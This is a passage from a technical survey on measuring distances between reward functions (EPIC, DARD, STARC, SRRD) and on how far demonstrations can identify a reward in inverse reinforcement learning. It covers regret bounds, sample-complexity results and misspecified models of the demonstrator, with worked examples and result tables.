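Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under rewards R₁ and R₂. Suppose someone replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because R₂ rates it at least as highly. The loss under R₁ is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). Skalse and colleagues compare this loss with the *range* of R₁, the gap between the best and worst possible returns. They define two properties of a distance d:

- It is *sound* if there is a constant U such that no replacement of this kind loses more than U × range × d(R₁, R₂).
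- It is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some replacement of this kind loses at least L × range × d(R₁, R₂). Two rewards that are both indifferent between all policies must also be at distance 0.

A distance between rewards is sound if a small value guarantees low regret, and complete if low regret guarantees a small value. Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC distances are sound and complete when there are finitely many states and actions.

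This covers more than the regret of optimal policies. While A is open, a fully trained agent has no regret under the swapped reward (2, 0, 1). But the swapped reward gives the same return, 10, to always going to C and to tossing a coin between A and B at each step. Under the reference, these policies earn 0 and 15, so someone who uses the swapped reward to choose between them can lose 15 out of a range of 20.

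EPIC has a regret bound but is not sound. The bound is proportional to the size of the reference reward, and that size can come from values that don't affect any policy's return. For example, if we add 900 to both the reference reward and its negation on the impossible move from A to B, the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders. But with equal weight on all 27 transitions, EPIC puts them only 0.005 apart, because the 900 dominates both canonical rewards.

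EPIC's bound still holds in this example. The first reward now has a root-mean-square size of about 173, so the bound allows a regret of about 3,700, although no policy in this world can lose more than 20. Increasing the irrelevant numbers brings the EPIC distance arbitrarily close to zero, while the agent still does the worst possible thing. Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs of rewards exist in every environment they consider. They argue that a loss should be judged against the range of possible losses, because its absolute size depends on the arbitrary scale of the reward.

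EPIC is not complete either. Suppose only the bus from A earns anything. One reward gives 1 if the bus goes to B and 0.1 if it goes to C, and another gives the reverse. Whatever route the bus takes, both rewards rank policies the same way, by how much they use the bus, with earlier rides counting for more. But EPIC gives the two rewards a positive distance. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can guarantee a large regret in every environment. STARC avoids this by making its guarantee for one environment at a time.

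### Equivalent up to constants

Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. If d₁ is complete and d₂ is sound, then

L₁ × range × d₁ ≤ largest possible loss ≤ U₂ × range × d₂

Dividing by L₁ and the range gives d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂, and swapping the two distances gives a bound in the other direction. Geometrically, these bounds hold because returns are linear in how often a policy makes each transition. After removing the directions in which a reward can change without affecting the ordering of policies, the worst loss depends on the angle between the two rewards, and every STARC distance measures that angle up to constants.

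Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC. They are right about which rewards count as nearly equivalent in the limit, and a closed formula with such guarantees is useful in proofs. Skalse and Abate, for example, build on STARC in their analysis of IRL. But the constants in these guarantees can be large and can differ between environments, so two STARC distances may rank the same candidates differently.

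### How well STARC predicts regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances and variants on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They started with 3,072 random pairs and moved from one reward towards the other in 16 steps, so that the test included both similar and unrelated rewards. For each pair, they measured the regret of optimising each reward when the other is correct, as a share of the range, and averaged the two. The table gives the correlation between distance and regret when both scaling and distance use the Euclidean norm.

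| Canonicalisation | All transitions weighted equally | Transitions weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.856 |

VAL did best, but the test conditions favoured it. In the generated environments, each action could lead to only about 5 of the 32 states, so when EPIC and DARD weighted all transitions equally, most of the transitions on which they compared rewards were impossible. Weighting transitions by their probability closed more than half of the gap to VAL for both methods.

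The choice of norm mattered about as much as the choice of canonicalisation. Across the norms tested, the correlations for VAL ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, even though all the versions are equivalent up to constants. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a variant of VAL that does not average over next states and so isn't a STARC distance. The test measured only the regret of optimal policies, so it provides little evidence about STARC's stronger guarantee for other policies.

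The second test used hand-written rewards in the Reacher environment, with the original reward as the reference. Here Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the value function with a neural network and estimate the distances from samples.

| Reward | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.90 |
| Reference plus a weaker second target | small | 1.26 |
| Random | about 1.41 | 1.38 |
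| Negated reference | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimates rank the rewards correctly, but they place the equivalent reward almost halfway to the opposite one. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the norm turns errors of either sign into positive distance. The value function V is a likely source of this noise. With a discount factor of 0.99, values can be 100 times as large as the reward for one step, so a 1 per cent error in V can be as large as the reward. An estimate of 0.90 for an unfamiliar reward would therefore be hard to interpret without the measured distance to a shaped copy of the reference for comparison.

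### Should the distance depend on the dynamics?

EPIC is designed to ignore the dynamics so that the reward can be used in a different environment. Wulfe and colleagues reply that in many physical settings the dynamics hardly change between learning and use. Skalse and colleagues do not consider dependence on the dynamics a meaningful limitation, since one can calculate a STARC distance with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used.

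Suppose someone swaps two signs in A in the three-place world, so that "go to A" now leads to B and "go to B" keeps the agent in A. The previously impossible move is now possible, so an agent trained on the altered reward shuttles between A and B to collect the extra 9. Starting from A, it earns about 14.7 under the reference reward instead of 20. The STARC distance was 0 under the old dynamics, so it did not indicate this loss. Under the new dynamics, the distance with VAL and the Euclidean norm is 0.82, or 0.41 when halved to match EPIC's scale.

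The EPIC distance of 0.20 reflected the error in advance, but one couldn't tell from it whether the error would ever matter. A learned reward might be at the same distance only because it gives arbitrary values to transitions in which a robot teleports. Calculating the distance in the new environment is more informative, if that environment is known. Otherwise, a distance that ignores the dynamics still has some value, and Skalse and colleagues prove that a class of EPIC-like distances keeps the weaker kind of regret bound in every environment. A reward meant for several known environments needs a separate STARC distance for each, because a good result in one guarantees nothing about the others.

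### When only a few transitions are on record

EPIC, DARD and STARC all assume that the reward is available for any transition their formulas require. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, consider cases where rewards are known only for a limited set of recorded transitions. A 10-by-10 grid with four actions has 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

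Missing transitions distort EPIC because its sampling formula adds up the available rewards but divides by the number there would be if none were missing, so each missing reward counts as zero. Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has eight states and a reward of 1 for every move, altered by random shaping. The canonical reward should always be 0. Over 1,000 random shapings, its standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77 per cent missing.

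Their own distance, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), uses eight terms instead of four:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ stands for states that follow s′, and S₂ for non-terminal states that follow s. S₃ stands for all starting states on record, and S₄ for the states that follow them. S₅ stands for states that follow S₁, and S₆ for states that follow S₂. The first four terms resemble EPIC's, but they use next states that actually follow in the data. On average, this leaves γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄) of the shaping, which the last four terms cancel.

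R(s, A, S₂) + γR(S₂, A, S₆) is the expected reward for two random steps from s. SRRD thus uses rewards up to two steps ahead, while EPIC uses one step and VAL uses the value of the whole future. Only the last two terms can pair a state with one that does not follow it. The data probably still contain some of the transitions required for these terms, because the states in S₁ are also in S₄ and those in S₂ are also in S₃.

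Nyanhongo and colleagues prove limits on how much shaping can remain when such unnatural pairs are missing from the data. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the relative error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/3Z for SRRD. They define this error relative to a maximum that increases with the number of terms in the formula. SRRD has twice as many terms as DARD, which alone could account for the factor of two between their limits.

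Simulations on 20-by-20 grids compared samples from a reward with samples from a shaped copy of it. SRRD approached the correct distance of 0 with less data than DARD, which generally needed less than EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, EPIC did only slightly better than a correlation of the raw rewards. However, every pair of rewards in these simulations was equivalent, so a distance that gave low values to all pairs would also have done well.

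### The cost of a value function

Nyanhongo and colleagues object to STARC because VAL requires a value function. Computing one iteratively can take about as much computation as learning a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. Skalse and colleagues had argued that the requirement is modest. They said that the distance can be computed exactly in polynomial time in small environments, and that large ones only require sampling transitions and estimating the value of one fixed policy, which is feasible wherever reinforcement learning is.

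Evaluating a random policy is usually easier than finding a good one, since the agent doesn't have to search for better behaviour. But each new reward needs its own value function, and the Reacher results suggest that learning an accurate one is harder than learning a rough one. The argument from sampling also depends on access to the environment or a simulator. Researchers who have only hospital records, for example, can't try out random treatments. SRRD suits such fixed records better, but its computation for each transition grows with the square of the number of sampled state-action pairs, as DARD's does.

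### Recognising agents by their rewards

The tests of DARD and STARC didn't include any rewards from IRL. The learned rewards in the DARD experiments came from regression and preferences, and the STARC experiments used rewards that were random or written by hand. Nyanhongo and colleagues did use IRL rewards, to test whether they could use a distance to identify which agent a reward came from.

They created agents with different behaviour, divided each agent's runs into sets and inferred a reward from each set. They then labelled 70 per cent of the rewards with the agent's identity and classified each of the others by a vote among its nearest labelled neighbours. The seven domains included StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records. The IRL methods were maximum entropy IRL, AIRL and preferential-trajectory IRL, an earlier method from the same research group. For comparison, they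 also used rewards that didn't come from IRL, such as game scores and hand-written formulas. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the seven domains.

| Source of the rewards | Raw correlation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game scores and hand-written rewards | 63.9% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 70.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 63.9% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| AIRL | 71.3% | 73.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
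| Preferential-trajectory IRL | 69.9% | 73.1% | 72.8% | 76.0% |

SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward source. Its largest lead was in a drone combat game with rewards from preferential-trajectory IRL, where it reached 78.3 per cent, against 65.1 for DARD and 63.7 for EPIC. With AIRL rewards in StarCraft II, DARD scored slightly higher than SRRD, at 78.1 per cent against 77.0. Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of the comparison, so the results don't show whether its value function would have justified the extra computation.

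They suggest that accuracy was highest for AIRL rewards because AIRL is designed to separate shaping from the reward. The raw correlations fit this explanation, since they were also highest for AIRL. But high accuracy shows only that the inferred rewards are consistent, not that they are correct, because the test never compares them with what the agents were actually pursuing. An IRL method that makes the same mistake every time it observes an agent would still produce rewards that are easy to recognise.

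## What demonstrations can and cannot determine, 2016 to 2026

Even unlimited demonstrations reveal only the demonstrator's policy, which is the probability that it takes each action in each state. If several rewards lead to the same policy, an observer can narrow the reward down only to that set. Researchers call this *partial identifiability*. The behavioural model affects how large the set is. Whether that size matters depends on where the reward will be used.

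### Demonstrators who never make mistakes

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, restate Ng and Russell's result as a formula for every reward that makes a given policy optimal. Their version is for tasks with a fixed number of steps. With discounting it becomes

R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − G(s, a)

Here V can be any function of the state, and E[V(s′)] is its average over the next states that action a leads to. G is a penalty that must be zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and can be zero or any positive number for the others. Under such a reward, counting future rewards, each demonstrated action is worth V(s) and every other action is worth V(s) − G(s, a), so no action is better than the demonstrated ones. The *feasible reward set* consists of all rewards of this form.

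The demonstrations determine which actions must have a penalty of zero, but not how large the other penalties are. For the demonstrator in the three-place world that always goes to A, if V is 20 everywhere, the reward is 2 − G. Penalties of 1 for B and 2 for C then give the reference reward (2, 1, 0), and exchanging them gives the swapped reward. Setting both V and G to zero gives the zero reward, which is feasible for every demonstrator. Even without the zero reward, feasible rewards can differ widely. The rewards (1, 0.99, 0) and (1, 0, 0.99) both make A the best place, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.86, compared with 1 for opposite rewards.

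A stronger assumption, that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time, excludes the zero reward. If such a demonstrator never goes to B, then B must be strictly worse than A. Skalse and Abate prove that under this assumption all rewards that fit the demonstrations have the same optimal policies, and that this can fail without it. Real demonstrators may not satisfy the assumption, since a commuter with two equally fast routes may always take the same one.

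Even with this assumption, demonstrations seldom determine the policy ordering, and the exceptions involve ties. For example, if the demonstrator sometimes goes to A, sometimes to B and never to C, any reward for arrival that fits the demonstrations must be equal for A and B and lower for C. All such rewards order the policies in the same way.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

The maximum causal entropy equations, also called the soft Bellman equation, relate the demonstrator's policy to its reward. With a temperature T, they set T log π(a | s) equal to Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the soft maximum T log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/T). Substituting R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] for Q and solving for the reward gives

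R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + T log π(a | s)

This is the formula for optimal demonstrators with −T log π(a | s) in place of the free penalty G(s, a). The demonstrator makes mistakes with large penalties less often than mistakes with small ones, so the observer can now infer the size of each penalty from how often the mistake occurs.

V can still be any function. If R is defined from V by the formula, then Q equals V(s) + T log π(a | s), and its soft maximum is V(s) + T log Σₐ π(a | s). The probabilities sum to 1, so the last term is zero and the soft maximum is V(s), as the soft Bellman equation requires. Kang proves that the equation has only one solution for each reward, so R produces the observed policy. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues prove in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that no other rewards for states and actions fit. Kang traces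 essentially the same result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in 2002.

For the noisy demonstrator in the three-place world, with T = 1 and γ = 0.9, setting V to 24.1 everywhere recovers the reference reward. Lowering V by 10 only at C gives rewards of 2, 1 and 9 for moves from A or B, and −8, −9 and −1 for moves from C. Both reward functions predict the same behaviour in every place.

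The free part of the formula, V(s) − γE[V(s′)], is potential shaping with −V as the potential. If the reward may also depend on the next state, only its average for each state and action enters the equations, so demonstrations also cannot detect S′-redistribution, which changes the reward across next states but preserves that average. Skalse and Abate prove that demonstrations determine the reward up to these two transformations for maximum causal entropy demonstrators, and also for Boltzmann-rational ones, which earlier work had not covered.

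Neither change affects the policy ordering, so in the same environment the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the behavioural model is correct.

### When the environment changes

Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid. A robot that tries to move right lands on the square to its right or on one of the two squares diagonally to the right, each a third of the time. The other three directions work in the same way. On a dry grid, by contrast, the robot lands exactly where it intends. Two rewards can be equivalent on the slippery grid and opposite on the dry one, as with this pair:

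| Where the robot lands | Reward P | Reward Q |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, trying to move right earns 1 on average under P and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under Q. Trying to move left earns −1 under both, and trying to move up or down earns 0. P and Q differ only by S′-redistribution, so no one can tell them apart from demonstrations on this grid. Once the grid dries, a robot trained on Q always moves left and earns −1 per step under P.

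A tiny change in the dynamics has the same effect if the rewards are large enough. Suppose landing straight right gives a reward of −199 and landing diagonally right gives 101, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery grid, trying to move right still gives an average reward of 1. If the chance of a straight landing rises from 33.3 to 34 per cent, the average drops to −1 and the robot goes left instead.

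Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics change in even one state, some pairs of rewards that fit the old demonstrations are at the greatest possible STARC distance from each other under the new dynamics. This holds for any demonstrator under each of the three behavioural models.

The theorem is about the worst reward functions in the set, and for small changes in the environment these have extreme values. In the example, rewards of around 100 and 200 produce a preference of size 1. If every landing had to be worth between −3 and 3, the same change in slipperiness would shift the average by at most 0.04. Caps and penalties on the size of the reward, which many IRL methods already use, therefore give some protection when the new environment is nearly the same as the old one. They don't help with a change as large as drying the grid, where rewards no larger than 2 are enough to reverse the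 robot's direction.

A different discount factor causes a similar problem, because potential shaping cancels only at the discount factor it was built for. If an observer using a factor of 0.9 infers a reward with a potential of 1,000 at some stopover, an agent with a factor of 0.89 gains an unintended reward of 10 by stopping there. Skalse and Abate prove that whenever actions affect where the agent goes, any change in the discount factor again allows the greatest possible distance.

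### Watching the demonstrator in several environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose a series of environments and watch an optimal demonstrator in each, as a psychologist might rearrange a mouse's maze and watch the mouse. Each environment gives a set of linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy, and the observer keeps only the rewards that satisfy all of them.

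Amin and Singh consider rewards that depend only on the state the agent reaches. They prove that two non-constant rewards of this kind lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment only if they differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. They treat this difference as a matter of units and remove it by rescaling each reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The reference reward (2, 1, 0) becomes (1, 0.5, 0).

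In the three-place world, closing A rules out the swapped reward, because the demonstrator then goes to B. To find out how good B is, the observer can offer a choice between B for certain and a lottery that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise. The demonstrator prefers the lottery when p is above 0.5. By always setting p to the middle of the remaining range, the observer halves the uncertainty about B with each choice, and ten choices locate its value to within about 0.001. Amin and Singh show that in general a logarithmic number of environments is enough if the observer can choose any dynamics. If only certain environments are available, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

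No series of experiments can rule out the zero reward. An agent with this reward is indifferent to everything and may happen to behave exactly like one with strong preferences, so a method guaranteed to recognise the indifferent agent would sometimes misjudge the agent with preferences. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to be correct only for agents that have preferences.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that several environments also help with maximum causal entropy demonstrators. The formula for the reward explains why. Suppose the observer sees policies π₁ and π₂ in two environments that may differ in their dynamics, their discount factor or both. The same reward must fit both, so for every state and action

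V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] + T log π₁(a | s) = V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)] + T log π₂(a | s)

Each state has two unknowns, and each state-action pair gives one equation. With three or more actions, there are more equations than unknowns, and often only a constant remains undetermined.

The shaped reward with 9 for moving from A to C fits the noisy demonstrator's behaviour perfectly at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.5, the shaping no longer cancels and the reward is equivalent to (2, 1, 4), so the model predicts that the demonstrator goes to C 84 per cent of the time. If the demonstrator still goes there 9 per cent of the time, an observer can rule out that reward. The observer has to know both discount factors, which is easier to arrange in a simulation than with people.

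Adding environments does not help identify the reward for something the demonstrator cannot control in any of them. For example, a knight changes square color on every move, so its moves cannot show whether the demonstrator prefers white squares, whatever the discount factor. Only an environment with a new kind of move could reveal that preference.

### Restricting the reward

Another remedy is to assume that the reward has a certain form. Kang shows that a maximum causal entropy demonstrator determines a reward that depends only on the current state, up to a constant, exactly when there is no non-constant V for which V(s) − γE[V(s′)] is the same for all actions within each state. The demonstrator's actions must affect the next state in enough different ways that shaping with any non-constant V would make the reward depend on the action. The three-place world meets this condition and the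 chessboard does not. AIRL's recovery theorem relies on a restriction of this kind. Such a restriction may be false. For example, a reward that depends only on the state cannot represent a demonstrator's dislike of effort.

Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state instead, which they call an *anchor*. Kang shows how this determines everything else. If the anchor action a₀ has a reward of zero, the reward formula becomes an equation for V alone:

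V(s) = γE[V(s′) | s, a₀] − T log π(a₀ | s)

The equation for V has a single solution, and substituting it into the reward formula gives the reward of every other action. In the three-place world, setting the reward for going to C to zero gives V = 0.9V + 2.41, so V is 24.1 and the formula gives the reference reward.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because the model can still explain any behaviour. But a wrong anchor can lead to the wrong behaviour in a new environment. Suppose the economist decides that staying put is neutral and sets its reward to zero in every place. The same calculation then gives 20 for the action "go to A" at C and −20 for "go to C" at A. These rewards don't change the agent's behaviour in the original world. But if attempts to go from C to A start failing nine times out of ten, leaving the agent at C, each attempt still earns 20. An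 agent trained on this reward will leave A, losing 20, and then earn 20 each time it tries to return, even when it fails. With the correct anchor, it would have no reason to leave A.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows when behaviour determines the weights of a reward that is a weighted sum of features, for maximum causal entropy demonstrators and tasks of fixed length. The weights are identifiable if every change to them changes the policy. The paper proves that the undetectable changes are the same whatever the true weights are, so an observer can check for them without knowing those weights. With one feature for each of the three places, adding the same amount to all three weights is undetectable, and dropping one feature removes this ambiguity.

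### Keeping the whole set

Metelli and colleagues (2021 and 2023) proposed estimating the entire feasible set, meaning all the reward functions consistent with the demonstrations. Like a Bayesian posterior, this set shows what the demonstrations leave undetermined, such as whether B is better than C. Choosing one reward function from the set requires a criterion beyond the demonstrations.

Their analysis assumes a simulator in which the observer can query any state and action. Zhao and colleagues extended the idea to recorded data. Their algorithm estimates the dynamics and the demonstrator's set of actions, then puts these estimates into the formula with V and G. Each choice of V and G gives a true reward and an estimated one, and the error is the largest distance between the two over all choices. This measure is at least as strict as the Hausdorff distance that earlier work used, which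 compares each member of one set with the nearest member of the other.

The distance between two rewards is the average difference between the values they give to the states that some evaluation policy visits, taken at the time step where that average is largest. Metelli and colleagues had required the values to agree in every state, even those no policy can reach, a requirement that can be met only with a simulator.

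Zhao and colleagues also subtract a safety margin from each estimated reward, and the margin is larger where data are scarce. With high probability, no estimated reward is then higher than the true reward for the same V and G. The margin is useful because training steers a policy toward places where the reward is wrongly high, as happened with the Mirage reward in the tests of EPIC. Zhao and colleagues prove that a reward leads to a near-optimal policy if it is never too high and is close enough to the true reward on a near-optimal policy.

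These guarantees hold for each V and G separately, but nobody knows which V and G belong to the demonstrator. The same applies to the transfer results, which show that a learned set remains accurate in a new environment that is similar enough to the old one. Both kinds of result limit the error from having too little data, but they do not reduce the ambiguity.

### How many demonstrations are enough

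The following results concern different objects and use different distances, so the rates are not directly comparable. They leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Data | What it bounds | Distance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, recorded data | Runs of H steps with the demonstrator's actions labelled | Feasible set | Difference in state values under one evaluation policy | Error ε after H⁴S²C/ε² runs |
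| Zhao and colleagues, active exploration | As above, but the learner chooses where to go | Feasible set | Difference in state values under any policy | Error ε after H⁴S²A/ε² runs |
| Belomestny and colleagues | One run of N steps | Policy | KL divergence, averaged over visited states | N^(−2k/(2k+d)) |
| Belomestny and colleagues | One run of N steps | One standard reward | Squared difference, averaged over the demonstrator's moves | N^(−2k/(2k+d)) |
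| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | n complete runs | Policy | KL divergence between whole runs | m/n |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | n complete runs | Reward weights | Squared error, scaled by its effect on behaviour | Tm/n |

In the rows for the feasible set, S is the number of states and A the number of actions. C measures how poorly the recorded data cover the evaluation policy, and equals 1 when the two match. Zhao and colleagues prove that any method needs at least H²SC·min(S, A)/ε² recorded runs, so when there are at least as many actions as states, only the dependence on H could be improved. If the data are the demonstrator's runs and the evaluation policy is also the demonstrator's, H³S²/ε² runs are enough. For 100 states and ten steps, with an error of 1 in values that can reach 10, this is ten million runs before constants. Estimating the whole set accurately takes a lot of data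 because the estimate must be good for every V at once.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average amount by which the estimated policy's log-probability for the demonstrator's actions is below the demonstrator's own. Belomestny and colleagues first fit a policy to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, without considering rewards. They then insert it into the reward formula and choose the V that makes the reward as small as possible on average. This step is a projection, which cannot enlarge the error. All the statistical difficulty is therefore in imitating the demonstrator, and the inferred reward contains no information beyond the policy, the known dynamics and the rule for choosing V.

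Their rate depends on the number of dimensions d that describe a state and on the smoothness k of the demonstrator's Q function. When k = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data in two dimensions and 64 times as much in 20. No method can do substantially better, even one that already knows the right V. The rate assumes exact knowledge of the dynamics and of how often the demonstrator visits each state. Belomestny and colleagues give a version that estimates both, but the estimates add further errors.

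Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid the dependence on dimensions by assuming known dynamics and a reward with m weighted features. Earlier error bounds for IRL shrank with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing the error tenfold took a hundred times as many runs. The new bound requires only ten times as many. The rates in the table hold when actions have deterministic outcomes and the model is correct. They prove that no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

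In that case, the expected KL divergence is about m/(2n) by standard statistical theory. For the 22 road features and roughly 1,850 training trips in the taxi study, this would be 0.006, which is very small compared with the drivers' routes' average log-probability of −6.85 under the fitted model. The model's predictions were probably limited by something other than a shortage of trips.

Fitting a reward is harder when actions have chance outcomes, because maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations and matching their feature counts then give different answers on finite data. The likelihood can have local maxima where an algorithm gets stuck, while feature matching has none but may need more runs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method has both advantages.

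Both error measures for rewards give little weight to actions that the demonstrator rarely takes. The demonstrator with a temperature of 0.2 hardly ever goes to C, so an error of 1 in the reward for going there adds only 0.00005 to Belomestny and colleagues' measure and about 0.0002 per move to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's, even though the error is as large as the entire difference between B and C. A reward can therefore be very close to the correct one by either measure and still lead an agent to the wrong place once A closes.

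Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee for feature matching does not require the demonstrator to follow the model. If no weights explain the demonstrator's behaviour, the estimate still converges to the weights whose predicted behaviour is closest to it in KL divergence. More runs make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to what the demonstrator wants.

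## When the demonstrator is modelled wrongly, 2018 to 2025

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates what can go wrong when an IRL method has the wrong behavioural model. In its example, a student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. A method that assumes people choose well apart from random slips can't attribute this to the student underestimating the work, and may instead infer that the student likes late nights or missing deadlines.

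Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate what a demonstrator wants from how it makes decisions. Inferring both together is therefore not enough to fix a wrong model of the demonstrator. They describe a demonstrator by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all of the demonstrator's skill and biases. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner may ignore the reward and always return the same policy. Without assumptions about the planner, every reward is therefore consistent with the observed behaviour.

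In the three-place world, these explanations all fit a demonstrator that always goes to A:

| Explanation | Reward for moving to A, B, C | Planner | Best way to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1, 0, 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Take it to A |
| Anti-rational | −1, 0, 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Keep it away from A |
| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | Goes to A whatever the reward | Nothing helps or harms |

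Watching a demonstrator in several environments can narrow down its reward if it is known to be optimal, but not if the way it chooses actions is unknown, because each explanation of its behaviour can then be extended to fit whatever it does in a new environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an assistant does, its regret under some reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour is at least half the largest regret possible.

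### Why simplicity does not help

The usual answer to such impossibility results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward. In the simplest explanation that fits, running the planner on the reward gives the demonstrator's policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three explanations in the table, so all three are almost as simple as the simplest one. Reversing the reward and having the planner reverse it back also takes very little code, so the true explanation is about as simple as one with exactly the opposite reward.

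Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is probably a good deal longer than the ones in the table. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that matches human judgement has to specify how much of each price is bias and how much is taste, which the policy alone doesn't determine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds.

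The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. They find that measures of simplicity that count running time don't solve the problem either.

The shortest program for a complicated policy may well compute it from the true planner and the true reward. The indifferent explanation would then contain the true reward inside its planner, but not labelled as a reward. Knowing how the demonstrator decides could help identify the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win money and think that the odds favour her hand, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think from his confident manner that his hand is better.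 These opposite rewards lead to the same move. An observer who could see whether Alice was calculating odds or studying her opponent would know which explanation was right, provided the observer could tell what each part of her reasoning represented.

### Learning the biases

People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone, and that IRL needs such assumptions too. Shah and colleagues tested two sets of assumptions weaker than the usual ones. Both sets assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. One also assumes that the observer knows the reward in some of these tasks, and the other that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

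They represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. When some rewards were known, they trained the network on 7,000 tasks with those rewards, then kept it fixed and adjusted the rewards of 1,000 other tasks until the predicted behaviour matched the demonstrator's. When none were known, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together on all 8,000 tasks.

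The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids. The 12 simulated demonstrators were an optimal one, five biased ones, and a version of each of these six with Boltzmann noise. Two of the biased demonstrators gave too much weight to immediate rewards, like people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but take the $100 when day 30 comes. One didn't foresee its own temptation and stopped at a small reward on the way to a large one, while the other foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. Of the other three, one was short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident.

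Each score below is the true reward that an optimal planner earns when it plans with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows the share of the optimal demonstrator's actions that each method predicted after the walls had moved.

| Method | Average of 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Same, with noise | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 61.3 |
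| Network, assuming Boltzmann noise | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 59.8 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 62.0 |
| Planner and rewards learned together | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 63.6 |
| Same, without the optimal starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 25.7 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption. But replacing the exact planner with a network lowered the score for the optimal demonstrator from 98.1 to 86.9 per cent, and Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their conclusion holds for the six demonstrators without noise, for which the exact planner always scored highest. With noise, the exact planner's score fell as low as 8.7 per cent, and across all 12 demonstrators it did worse than the learned planners.

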